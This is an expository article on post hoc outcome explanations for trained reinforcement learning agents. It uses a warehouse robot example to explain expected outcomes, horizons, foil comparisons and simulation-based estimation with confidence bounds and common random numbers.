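# Explaining what a trained agent can be expected to do, from simulation or logged data, without changing the agent

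## What an outcome explanation says, and what access it needs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions in an environment and collecting numerical rewards. Such agents have beaten human professionals at Go and poker, and researchers have tried them on traffic signals, robot arms and building heating. An agent usually stores what it has learned in a neural network, which people can't simply read. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to make these agents understandable to the people who build, check or work beside them.

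An outcome explanation accounts for an action by what is likely to follow: the states the agent will reach, the events that will occur and the reward it will collect. For example, if a warehouse robot takes the longer of two routes, its operator might want to know how likely each route is to lead to an on-time delivery. Many of these explanations are post hoc, meaning that an analyst produces them after training without changing the agent. What the analyst can work out depends on the access available, such as a simulator or logged data.

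### States, policies and runs

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state $s$, a description of the situation at that moment. The agent takes an action $a$, the environment moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$, and the agent may receive a reward $r(s, a)$. The state, action, next state and reward of one step make up a transition. The model assumes that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history.

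The agent's policy, $\pi$, is the rule that gives its action in every state or, if it acts partly at random, the odds $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action. Put the policy and the environment together and they produce a run, a sequence of transitions from some starting state onward. Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, a systematic review of the field, gives the probability of a run $\tau$ of $T$ steps as

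$$p(\tau \mid \pi) = p_0(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\, \pi(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $p_0(s_0)$ is the probability of starting in state $s_0$. Suppose the starting state is fixed, so that $p_0(s_0) = 1$. The policy goes left with probability 0.9, and going left works with probability 0.8 because the floor is slippery. From there the policy always goes forward, which works half the time. The run in which both moves succeed has probability $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 1 \times 0.5 = 0.36$.

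Two of those four numbers come from the agent and two from the floor, so an analyst with a perfect copy of the policy still lacks two of them. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) start from the same observation that nobody can compute an agent's future actions directly from its policy, because the future states are unknown. To explain one action, the analyst fixes the current state and that action, then adds up the probabilities of all the runs in which the outcome of interest occurs. Outside toy problems there are too many runs to list, so the analyst has to estimate the sum, for example from sampled runs or records.

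Reward enters through the return, the total reward over a run with later rewards counting for less:

$$r(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t), \qquad \gamma < 1.$$

With the discount factor $\gamma$ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 7.29. The Q-value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ afterwards. Many agents learn estimates of these values and pick the action with the highest estimate. In Q-learning, a common algorithm, the agent updates its estimate for $(s,a)$ after each transition, moving it a little towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

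A Q-value is a prediction about the future compressed into a single number, in units of reward. The update uses the next state and then discards it, so a value of 7.29 could stand for a certain reward of 10 in three steps or for a chance of a much larger one. In *Explainable robotic systems*, Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020) argue that it is pointless to tell a non-expert that a robot went left because that action's Q-value was −0.181, even if that was the best value available, whereas almost anyone can understand a 73.6% probability of reaching the goal.

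### Two questions about one action

Most methods for explaining single actions estimate which parts of the input drove the choice. These are called feature-importance methods, and their best-known product is the saliency map, which overlays a heat map on the agent's input image to show which regions mattered. One way to make a saliency map is to blur a small patch of the image, feed the altered image to the agent, measure how much its policy changes, and repeat this across the image. Another is to use the network's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each part of the input. When the input is a list of numbers, analysts often use SHAP, which divides the credit for a decision among the input features using a rule from game theory.

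Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reproduces an example from the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The agent moves right, and an importance map highlights Ms. Pac-Man and the pills along the right-hand path, but not the icon for one of the player's lives. This is useful to know because an agent fixated on the icon would be worrying. But the map doesn't show whether Ms. Pac-Man will reach the pills or run into a ghost on the way.

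Saliency maps can leave unclear even what the agent responded to. Bekkemoen notes that when a map highlights a car, the agent may have responded to the car, its colour or its edges. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in an earlier survey also titled *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, consider saliency insufficient for explaining these agents because the conclusions people draw from the maps are highly subjective.

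An outcome explanation describes what will follow from an agent's action. Cruz and colleagues contrast it with explanations of the form "I chose action A because of this feature F of the state". Their example of an outcome explanation gives one action an 85% chance of completing the task, against 38% for the alternative. Neither form can replace the other. Someone who knows that an action succeeds 85% of the time still can't tell whether the agent chose it by attending to the obstacle or to a stain on the floor.

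The second question matters more for an agent than for an image classifier, whose output for one picture does not affect the next. An agent's action changes the states it will meet later, and the reward that justifies the action may arrive many steps afterwards, so the reason for the action often lies outside the current input. Baier, Keane and colleagues, in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026), observe that feature attribution leaves out how an action contributes to the agent's long-term objective and how the agent expects to handle the possible consequences.

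Saulières counts 54 papers published up to 2024 that explain single actions by feature importance and 31 that explain them by expected outcomes. Sixteen of those 31 describe future states and 10 describe rewards.

### Where post hoc outcome explanations fit

Bekkemoen sorted 189 studies by what happens to the agent. Eighteen of them cover interpretable agents, whose policies a person can read directly, such as a small decision tree or a short list of rules. For example, one rule for a toy car that must climb out of a valley amounts to accelerating right when the car is on the right-hand slope and moving fast to the right. The policy is its own explanation, so the explanation cannot misdescribe it. Bekkemoen points out that reading such a policy still does not reveal the short-term or long-term consequences of an action. The policy only maps the current state to an action, so a reader of the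 rules has the $\pi$ terms of the product but not the $p$ terms.

A further 61 studies build an explanation mechanism into the agent's design or training. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020), the agent stores extra information while it learns, which it can later use to show the states it expected to reach. Those states can't be recovered from the Q-values alone. Other researchers split the reward into named parts before training, such as gold, monster and cliff in a small grid world, so that the agent learns a separate Q-value for each. Built-in mechanisms sometimes improve performance, but they require training the agent from scratch or fine-tuning it, so they don't help a company that wants to keep its finished agent unchanged and needs evidence that it is safe.

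The remaining group, post hoc explanation, is the largest at 112 studies. The three counts add up to more than 189 because some studies fall into more than one group. Labels vary between surveys. Bekkemoen calls built-in mechanisms "intrinsic explainability", while Saulières uses "intrinsic" for policies that are readable by design.

Only 7 of the 112 post hoc studies explain an agent by its expected outcomes, while 25 deal with feature importance and 34 imitate the agent with a simpler model. At least three of the seven are by Cruz and colleagues or extend their work. The main search ended in July 2022, with a supplementary search in July 2023, so later work is not counted. Saulières's count of 31 cannot be used to measure growth since then, because it includes both built-in and post hoc methods and uses different categories.

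Bekkemoen makes three claims about this small group:

- The methods need either an environment in which the analyst can simulate the agent or data that already exist.
- They require no modification of the agent.
- They suit someone who wants to understand the long-term behaviour of a pretrained agent from a given state.

This is sound as a general description, and the need for a simulator or data follows almost directly from the formula for a run. The work of Cruz and colleagues shows the description's limits. They estimate a robot's probability of success in three ways. The memory-based method stores the state-action pairs of each training episode and divides each pair's occurrences in successful episodes by its total occurrences. The learning-based method instead learns a table of success probabilities in parallel with the Q-values; *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions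 in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (2022) adds that a function approximator can replace the table. The introspection-based method converts the Q-values into a probability by a logarithmic transformation.

None of these methods changes how the agent acts, but the first two, as Cruz and colleagues run them, collect their data while the agent is learning. An analyst who starts after training with no stored episodes would have to run the agent again to get them. The introspection-based method needs neither a simulator nor records once the Q-values exist. Cruz and colleagues report that its estimates stayed close to the memory-based ones in simulated tasks, though its conversion from reward to probability can only be as good as the Q-values it uses.

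Milani and colleagues put this work in a category of explanations that generally need extra information or learning during training, and conclude that nobody can generate such explanations post hoc. That conclusion is too strong for the introspection-based method but roughly right for the other two, unless someone kept the records.

The claim about suitability is a recommendation that no head-to-head test supports. For questions about long-term consequences, Bekkemoen later recommends reward decomposition and the method of Yau and colleagues, both of which are built into the agent. Bekkemoen chose these methods because other researchers had adopted and extended them, which few had done with the post hoc methods. Neither method can be used on an already trained agent without retraining it.

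### What the analyst can get at

According to Bekkemoen, fewer post hoc methods than built-in methods need access to the agent's internal logic, but post hoc methods need more access to the environment. It helps to separate the kinds of access an analyst may have.

- **Recorded runs only.** The analyst can count what followed a given action in a given state. The records cannot show what the agent would do in a state that never came up.
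- **The right to query the policy in any state.** The analyst submits a state, including an invented one, and receives the action or the odds of each action. This supplies every $\pi$ term in the probability of a run and none of the $p$ terms. It is enough for many methods that imitate an agent with a decision tree.
- **The Q-values.** These allow a comparison between the chosen action and any other, in units of reward. Some agents do not have them, because their training adjusts the policy directly.
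- **The weights.** With the network itself, the analyst can inspect every intermediate computation. Gradient-based saliency maps need this.
- **A simulator that the analyst can reset to a chosen state.** This supplies the $p$ terms. Together with policy queries it lets the analyst generate as many runs as time allows. The reset matters because the question usually concerns one particular situation, and a simulator that always starts from the beginning may rarely get there.

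Having one kind of access does not guarantee having another. A developer may own the weights but have no usable simulator, while a customer may have an accurate model of its own building but only the right to query the robot's policy.

Access to the weights does not reliably make up for a missing simulator either. Chung and colleagues tested this on Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. They trained four agents, then trained separate predictors to forecast each agent's next five actions. A forecast counted as correct only if all five actions were right. For MuZero, an agent that searches through predicted futures before it moves, access to the agent's internal plan raised accuracy from 40% to 87%. Two of the other agents make no explicit plan. Access to their internal activations moderately improved forecasts of their actions, but did not improve forecasts of whether they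 would step on a marked square. The square did not affect reward, and Chung and colleagues suggest that these agents may not have represented it. An analyst may well want to forecast outcomes like this one that do not affect the agent's reward.

A method can leave the agent unchanged and still require nearly every kind of access on the list. In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) explain a trained agent by simulating the consequences of its policy and comparing them with those of a course of action the user proposes. This doesn't affect the agent's training, but it requires a model of the transitions, either given or learned separately from data. It also requires the agent's Q-values and reward function, because the method builds the user's alternative by adding a bonus to the Q-values and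 uses the reward function to set the size of that bonus. The analyst also needs the agent's procedure for turning Q-values into actions, so that the alternative behaves as this agent would if it preferred the user's suggestion. Finally, someone has to train classifiers that translate raw states into terms such as "next to a trap", and van der Waa and colleagues suggest doing this while the agent is still exploring. An outside auditor who can only query the finished agent could supply almost none of this.

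## Stating the question: outcomes, horizon and comparison

Before running a simulator or opening a log, the analyst has to decide which outcomes to report, how many future steps to cover and which alternative to compare the agent's action with. These choices can greatly change an explanation even when every number in it is correct.

### The robot at the junction

The robot stands at a junction with a parcel to deliver. It can enter a short aisle, where something occasionally blocks the way, or take a longer route around the shelves. It can't switch routes once it has entered one. The reward is +10 for a delivery, −20 for getting stranded and −1 for every step, with no discounting. The run ends when the robot delivers the parcel or gets stranded.

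| | Short aisle | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered without trouble | step 3, probability 0.80 | step 5, probability 0.98 |
| Delivered after a blockage | step 8, probability 0.15 | does not happen |
| Stranded | step 6, probability 0.05 | step 4, probability 0.02 |
| Average number of steps | 3.90 | 4.98 |
| Expected return | 4.60 | 4.42 |

The expected return weights each ending by its probability. For the short aisle this gives

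$$0.80\,(10-3) + 0.15\,(10-8) + 0.05\,(-20-6) = 4.60,$$

and for the long route $0.98\,(10-5) + 0.02\,(-20-4) = 4.42$. The agent takes the short aisle because its return is higher. Judging by the returns, the routes are nearly equivalent, but the robot is two and a half times as likely to get stranded in the short aisle.

The table also shows where the advantage of 0.18 comes from. The short aisle saves 1.08 steps on average, but it loses 0.30 in delivery reward and 0.60 in stranding penalties. If everything else stays the same, the long route has the higher return when the penalty for a stranding is more than 26. An operator who would set the penalty at 30 therefore has a good reason to overrule the robot, and could not have found that reason from the two returns alone.

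### Which outcomes to report

Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, give the basic definition. An outcome function $o(s, a, s')$ assigns a number to each transition. The expected future outcome is the average of that number $h$ steps after the action:

$$O_h^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,o_h \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\,\right].$$

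Here $o_h$ is the number assigned to the transition at step $h$. The run starts in state $s$ with action $a$, and the policy $\pi$ chooses every later action. Step $h = 0$ is the action being explained, so the robot's third step is $h = 2$.

If the outcome is the reward, the discounted sum of these averages is the Q-value:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{h=0}^{\infty} \gamma^h\, O_h^{\pi}(s,a).$$

This works because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. Applying the same sum to any other outcome gives a value function for that outcome instead of for reward.

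A Q-value adds up expected discounted rewards, so the individual terms cannot be recovered from it. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past a row of coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. The discounted rewards at each step are 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26 for up and 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81 for down. Towers and colleagues retrain the agent's value network to output these numbers, so their explanation is built into the agent, but an analyst can ask for the same breakdown of any agent.

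For the robot, the expected rewards in the short aisle are −1, −1, +7, −0.20, −0.20, −1.20, −0.15 and +1.35. They add up to 4.60, and most of the gain comes at step 3. The −1.20 at step 6 is still ambiguous, because it could come from a small penalty that the robot always receives or, as here, mostly from a small chance of a large one.

Using events as outcomes removes that ambiguity. If the outcome function is 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise, the expected future outcome is the probability that the event happens at that step. Ruggeri and colleagues argue that people find these probabilities particularly easy to interpret. Their example is a simulated taxi that uses fuel and sometimes gets stuck in traffic. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi will probably pick up its passenger at step 4 or 5 and drop them off at step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it will probably refuel first and pick up the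 passenger around step 18 or later. The probabilities therefore show that the policy has learned a fuel threshold.

An analyst can calculate expected rewards from event probabilities if exactly one of the listed events happens at each step and each event always carries the same reward. The analyst multiplies each event's probability by its reward and adds the results. At the robot's third step in the short aisle, a delivery has probability 0.80 and a net reward of 9, while carrying on has probability 0.20 and a reward of −1, so the expected reward is 7.

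The sum of an event's probabilities over several steps has a different meaning depending on whether the event can recur. A parcel arrives at most once, so the probability of delivery by a deadline is the sum of its arrival probabilities at every step up to and including the deadline. If the deadline is step 5, the short aisle has an 80% chance of meeting it and the long route 98%. If the deadline is step 4, the long route has no chance. For an event that can recur, the sum is an expected count. An expected count of 0.8 collisions could mean an 80% chance of one collision or an 8% chance of ten.

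Some outcomes have no natural unit. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, explain the plans of a mobile robot that has to cross a building quickly without hitting obstacles or disturbing the occupants. They report collisions as an expected count and travel time in minutes. The designer scores intrusiveness in penalty points, but a total of such points would mean nothing to the user, so the explanation gives the expected number of places where the robot will be "non-intrusive", "somewhat intrusive" or "very intrusive".

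### Translating raw states into concepts

An event such as "stranded" has to be recognisable in the agent's data, which may consist only of coordinates and sensor readings. Van der Waa and colleagues use a set of classifiers to translate the data into such events. In their example, an agent crosses a grid world from the bottom left corner to the top right while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. The function $\mathbf{k}$ takes a raw state and returns a list of true-or-false concepts, such as whether the agent is next to a wall or a trap. The function $\mathbf{t}$ takes those concepts and an action and returns the probabilities of outcomes such as reaching the goal or ending up in a trap. The developer can also flag each outcome as positive or negative, which affects only how the explanation presents it.

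The agent still learns and acts on the raw states and never uses these concepts, so someone can change the vocabulary without changing the policy. But the concepts add a source of error. Suppose a classifier for "stranded" misses one stranded run in ten and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. The robot's estimated risk would be about 5.5% in the short aisle and 2.8% on the long route, and the risk ratio would shrink from 2.5 to just under 2.

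The vocabulary may also lack the concept that matters. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to detect this when a user's proposed plan fails. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a user might ask why the character jumps over a skull instead of walking left. The program lists every concept that is false in the state where walking left failed. It then samples nearby states where walking left works and removes any concept that is also false in one of them. If "skull not on left" remains, the program gives it as the explanation. If no concept remains, the program reports that the vocabulary is incomplete. The method assumes an environment without chance, although Sreedharan and colleagues expect it to extend to others.

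Concepts decoded from an agent's inputs cannot describe what its sensors miss. *SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) explains a traffic-signal agent by decoding its 21 input numbers into concepts such as the queue length in each lane. In their test, a stationary vehicle blocks a lane upstream of the sensors, and the decoded queue stays "light" while traffic builds up out of range. Ten seconds into the blockage, their program did advise the operator to override the agent. They attribute this to the blockage's effects further downstream, but so little time had passed that the advice may have had another cause.

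Some questions about an agent concern its habits rather than outcomes. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, consider warehouse robots that habitually speed towards each other and swerve at the last moment. They measure such a habit by the probability that the policy picks the relevant actions in a fixed set of situations. This needs no simulated runs, but it doesn't measure how often the robots will crash.

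### How far ahead to look

An explanation can cover only a finite number of steps, $H$. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, a reward $h$ steps ahead can contribute at most $\gamma^h$ to the value. Adding these up from step $H$ onward gives the most that the explanation can leave out:

$$\sum_{h=H}^{\infty} \gamma^h = \frac{\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$ and a horizon of 30 steps, the limit is 4.29, which is large compared with the maximum total value of 20. With 100 steps it falls to 0.12. For larger rewards, the analyst multiplies the limit by the size of the largest possible reward. A higher $\gamma$ requires a much longer horizon. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit takes about 670 steps to fall to 0.12.

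This is a worst case, and the true omission is often far smaller because runs end. Ruggeri and colleagues trained their taxi's policy with a discount factor of 0.99 and explained it over 30 steps. With that discount factor and rewards no larger than 1, the formula would allow the explanation to miss up to 74 out of a possible 100. In their examples, the taxi usually finishes within the 30 steps, but when it has to refuel, the drop-off is expected only at steps 23 to 29. A horizon of 20 would have shown the refuelling and left out the drop-off. Their explanations use no discounting, so the formula gives no limit on the omission, and the analyst has to rely on the runs ending.

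A horizon that omits little value can still leave out events people care about. With a five-step horizon, the robot's short aisle still has a return of 4.60, because the expected rewards at steps 6, 7 and 8 cancel out. But this horizon excludes the stranding at step 6, so the short aisle shows no risk of stranding, against 2% on the long route, and the more dangerous route looks safer. The 20% of short-aisle runs still unfinished at step 5 are a warning sign, and the share of unfinished runs is worth reporting with any horizon. For this robot, a horizon of eight steps leaves nothing out.

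Towers and colleagues combine all reward beyond the horizon into one final entry, so the parts still add up to the Q-value. They also let each entry cover several steps, which extends the horizon but gives less detail. With two entries of two steps each, the drone's upward path becomes 0, 0 and a remainder of 3.26, so the user can see that the reward comes late but not at which step.

A longer horizon isn't always better. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) shows users what a car on a simulated highway would have done over seven steps after a different action. With fewer steps, the two futures don't have time to separate, while with more, what the viewer sees depends increasingly on later states and less on the decision in question.

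### What to compare the action with

People rarely state the comparison in a why-question. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, give the example of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who said he robbed banks "because that's where the money is". He explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed anything. Researchers call the alternative in such a question the foil.

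Besch and Gerstenberg gave about 200 people 15 short scenarios. Some participants picked the foil they thought a questioner had in mind, while others judged what might happen next, what was most similar to the actual event, or what could have happened instead. Judgments of what could have happened instead best predicted the chosen foils, explaining 67% of the variation, compared with 37% for similarity and 33% for what might happen next. Four now-outdated language models matched the most common human choice in 5 to 12 of the 15 scenarios. Software that guesses the foil from a typed question may therefore answer the wrong question. It seems safer to state the foil in the answer.

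When nobody has specified a foil, a common default is the agent's second choice. Amitai and colleagues use the action with the second-highest value, and Gozlan and Goldman use the second most likely action. This is reasonable for a general overview, but it won't help an operator who expected the robot to wait at the junction if waiting ranks last among the agent's options.

The simplest foil is one different action. The analyst forces that action, lets the agent's own policy take over, and compares the expected outcomes with those of the agent's original choice. This requires transitions and query access to the policy, but no Q-values. Ruggeri and colleagues compare a low-fuel taxi's choice to go south with going east. Going south leads to an early pickup and drop-off but carries roughly a 50% chance of running out of fuel, whereas after going east the policy refuels first. Over 30 steps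 the two have similar risks of running out, and south does better mainly because the eastward trip is longer and includes a fuel stop.

A single forced action can be too brief to answer the question. If the robot could turn around, forcing it one step along the long route might only make it reverse and enter the short aisle. The comparison would then show the effect of a wasted step, not of taking the long route. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by letting the user hold the alternative action for a chosen period.

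### Comparing whole policies

A user may want to compare two strategies. In the grid world of van der Waa and colleagues, the user asks why the agent goes up and then right, instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up. They turn this suggestion into a foil policy by adding a bonus to the agent's Q-values:

$$Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a).$$

$Q_t$ contains the agent's learned Q-values. $Q_I$ is a bonus for the user's preferred actions, which are going right and then going up once the classifier detects a wall on the right. The foil policy picks actions from $Q_f$ the same way the agent picks them from $Q_t$. In the warehouse, the values of 4.60 and 4.42 differ by 0.18, so a bonus of 0.20 is enough to send the robot along the long route. Building the foil policy is the step that needs the agent's Q-values.

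The analyst trains $Q_I$ in simulation, using a special reward for following the user's suggestion. With the discount factor written as $\gamma$, it is

$$R_I(s_i,a_f) = \frac{\gamma_f}{\gamma}\; e^{-\left(d(s_i,s_t)/\sigma\right)^2}\,\left[R(s_i,a_f) - R(s_i,a_t)\right](1+\epsilon),$$

where $s_t$ is the state in question, $s_i$ a simulated later state, $d$ the distance between them, $a_f$ the user's action and $a_t$ the agent's. The parameter $\sigma$ controls how far the suggestion reaches. At a distance of $\sigma$ the bonus has 37% of its full weight, and at $3\sigma$ almost none, so the foil policy gradually returns to the agent's own. A larger $\epsilon$ strengthens the preference for the user's action. The foil's own discount factor, $\gamma_f$, sets how shortsighted the bonus is. When it is close to 1, the agent may depart from the suggestion for a while if this creates more chances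 to follow it later.

As printed, van der Waa and colleagues' formula gives a negative bonus whenever the user's action earns less than the agent's at that step, so it discourages the action they want to promote. Swapping the two rewards corrects the sign but still fails for the robot. Both routes give a reward of −1 on the first step, so the difference is zero and the foil policy would enter the short aisle anyway. A bonus based on the gap in Q-values would meet the condition they state in words, that the user's action should end up with a higher value than the agent's choice.

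Van der Waa and colleagues prefer to give the agent a bonus for following the user's suggestion. Forcing it to follow the suggestion exactly would be easier, but with a bonus the agent can still abandon the suggestion for a much larger reward. The drawback is that the user may get an answer about a different plan from the one they proposed.

The last step is to simulate both policies, translate the states and actions into concepts, and report what happens under one policy but not the other. Van der Waa and colleagues do this for the most probable run of each policy, though they mention that a model covering many possible runs could be used instead. For the robot, the most probable runs end in delivery at step 3 under one policy and step 5 under the other. The explanation would be that the short aisle is two steps faster, and it would leave out stranding. Ruggeri and colleagues object more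 generally that the most probable run can leave out other possible outcomes, and they propose averaging over all possible runs.

Other methods build a foil policy without the agent's Q-values. In Kim and colleagues' system, a language model writes the alternative policy as a short program from the user's description, a second model checks that the program matches the request, and a simulator runs it. They tried this on a controller that regulates water levels in four connected tanks, with questions such as why the agent didn't act like a simple on-off switch. Saulières lists six works that compare the agent's course of action with an alternative. Two start from the user's question, and three search for an alternative automatically.

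Sukkerd and colleagues also generate the foils automatically, but choose them to expose trade-offs. For each objective, their planner looks for a policy that does better on that objective and that no other policy beats on every objective. The explanation lists what the user would gain and lose by switching, for example a trip 5 minutes shorter with 0.4 more expected collisions. For the warehouse robot, the explanation would be that the long route cuts the risk of stranding from 5% to 2% and adds about one step on average. To find these alternatives, the planner needs a full model of the environment, which many owners of a trained agent lack.

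A comparison isn't always necessary. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) describes a user study in which people often preferred complete explanations to ones that gave only the differences, and the complete ones never did worse, at least when they were a reasonable size. The robot's outcome table is short enough to show in full.

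## Working from a simulator: repeated runs and their errors

We assumed the probabilities in the robot's outcome table were known. In a real warehouse nobody knows them, but an analyst with a simulator can estimate them by running the agent many times from the junction and counting how often each outcome occurs.

### The procedure

1. Reset the simulator to the state in question, which here is the junction with a parcel on board.
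2. Force the action to be explained, such as entering the short aisle.
3. Let the agent's own, unmodified policy choose every later action.
4. Stop at the horizon or the end of the run, and record which outcomes occurred and when.
5. Repeat with new random numbers, then divide the count of each outcome by the number of runs.
6. Do the same for the foil, the long route.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 short-aisle runs end in a stranding. The estimate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.8% to 6.5%. If the analyst repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the simulator's true probability. The interval accounts only for chance variation between runs. If the simulator has the wrong odds, more runs will narrow the interval around the wrong number.

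### How many runs

A single run isn't enough to show what an agent can be expected to do. The robot doesn't get stranded in its most likely run, for example, so that run leaves out a possible outcome. Longer horizons make the problem worse. If the most likely transition has a 90% probability at each of 30 steps, a run has only about a 4% chance of following the most likely transition at every step.

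Van der Waa and colleagues construct a run by taking the most probable transition at each step, but this may not give the most likely run. Suppose the first step leads to A with probability 0.6 and to B with probability 0.4. From A there are three equally likely continuations, and from B only one. Their method chooses a run through A with probability 0.2, although the run through B has probability 0.4.

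A handful of runs is not much safer. The chance that $N$ runs all miss an event with probability $p$ is $(1-p)^N$, so 20 runs of the short aisle miss the stranding risk 36% of the time. To have a probability $c$ of seeing the event at least once, the analyst needs

$$N \geq \frac{\log(1-c)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

*A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification* (2022) uses the same formula to set the number of test runs for safety-critical systems of any complexity.

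| Probability of the event | Chance that 20 runs miss it | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 2% | 67% | 149 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

Measuring a probability takes more runs than seeing the event once. Hoeffding's inequality gives a number that is always sufficient. For an error of at most $\alpha$ with confidence $1-\delta$, it is

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\alpha^2},$$

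which comes to 4,612 runs for an error of 0.02 at 95% confidence. This has to cover the hardest case, an event that happens half the time. If the true probability is near 5%, about 460 runs give roughly the same precision. But an error of two percentage points is too coarse for the robot, whose two risks differ by only three. For very rare failures the bound becomes useless. *Probability Estimation with Truncated Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2019) calculates that an error of one in a million, at 99.9% confidence, would require 3.8 trillion simulations.

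By the rule of three, if an event never happens in $n$ runs, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about $3/n$. After 300 runs without a stranding, the risk could still be as high as 1%. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 warning that observing no events does not show that the risk is zero. An honest explanation would therefore be "no strandings in 300 runs, so the risk is probably below 1%".

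Hoeffding's inequality also gives a limit for this case, but it is much looser, at 7.1% after 300 clean runs. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes a Bayesian alternative, where the analyst starts with a prior estimate of the risk and updates it after each run. If the analyst initially treats all levels of risk as equally likely, the limit is again about 1%.

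### Comparing two actions with the same random numbers

It is usually better to run the routes in pairs that share random numbers than to run each route 1,000 times with unrelated ones. In a pair, the same forklift turns up at the same moment in both runs. Statisticians call this method common random numbers. Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, use it to train agents. They point out that the action is the only difference between paired runs, while independent runs also differ in luck.

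With $M$ pairs and outcomes $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ under the two actions, the variance of the estimated difference is

$$\frac{1}{M}\left[\operatorname{Var}(Y_1) + \operatorname{Var}(Y_0) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(Y_1, Y_0)\right].$$

If the two routes are run with unrelated random numbers, the covariance is zero, and the analyst needs about 2,600 runs of each route to estimate the difference in stranding risk to within one percentage point. In the best case for pairing, every disturbance that strands the robot on the long route also strands it in the short aisle, and about 1,100 pairs are enough. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) confirms that the saving depends on the correlation between paired outcomes. Without that correlation, pairing does no better than independent runs, and by the formula a negative correlation makes the estimate less precise than independent runs would.

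Starting both simulations from the same seed, the number that initialises the random generator, often isn't enough to keep their random events matched. Many simulators draw all their random numbers from one stream. If the robot's turn into the short aisle triggers one extra draw, every later event in that run gets a different number from the same event in the other run, and the forklifts no longer behave the same way in both. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) solves this by computing each random number from a label for the event it determines. In simulations of a programme to prevent severe bleeding after childbirth, *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) found that paired results were more strongly correlated when the random numbers were properly matched than when the runs used a shared seed and a single stream.

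Using a single pair of runs to claim what would have happened in a particular run, for example that the long route would have saved the robot, can be misleading. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) shows why. Suppose the outcome of one action is a random number $U$ between 0 and 1, and the outcome of the other is $U$ in one simulator and $1-U$ in another. Both simulators produce the same frequencies for each action, so no amount of ordinary data can distinguish them. Yet if a run scored 0.9, the other action would have scored 0.9 in the first simulator and 0.1 in the second. The average difference between the actions is the same in both simulators and is safe to report, but the difference within one pair depends on how the programmer set up the random numbers.

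### What published methods do with the runs

COViz, the highway-driving program of Amitai and colleagues, runs a seven-step alternative from every state of a simulated drive. At each state it saves the simulation, forces the agent's second choice, then reloads the saved state and continues with the preferred action. The viewer sees the two futures together, with a red rectangle marking the alternative car. Amitai and colleagues simulated 200 drives but ran only one alternative from each state, so COViz can illustrate a consequence but not estimate how often it happens. To summarise an agent, the program ranks states by how much the agent's value estimates differ at the ends of the two runs, and shows the top four. In an environment with a lot of chance, this ranking would favour states where one of the runs was unusually lucky.

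*Know your Trajectory* (2025) similarly forbids the original action at each state of a run and compares the total reward and length of the resulting runs. The premise is that an optimal run should be demonstrably better than its alternatives. This test can mislead when it compares single runs. With the stranding penalty raised to 30, the long route is the better choice, but the short aisle would still win 80% of comparisons between single runs, because it is usually faster and only occasionally ends in stranding.

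Gozlan and Goldman's traffic-signal program builds a tree of possible futures three decisions deep, covering about 15 seconds of traffic. At each point, it draws 100 actions from the policy and calls the simulator once for each distinct action. The counts on the branches therefore measure how often the policy would choose each action, not how often each outcome would follow. If the traffic is partly random, each branch shows only one possible outcome of its action.

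Their deployed agent always takes its most probable action, while the tree samples from all actions, so the tree can contain futures the agent would never produce. For agents that have only Q-values, the program converts these values into probabilities. With the robot's Q-values of 4.60 and 4.42, this would give the short aisle 54% and the long route 46%, even though the robot always takes the short aisle. Step 3 of the procedure above should therefore use the policy exactly as the deployed agent does.

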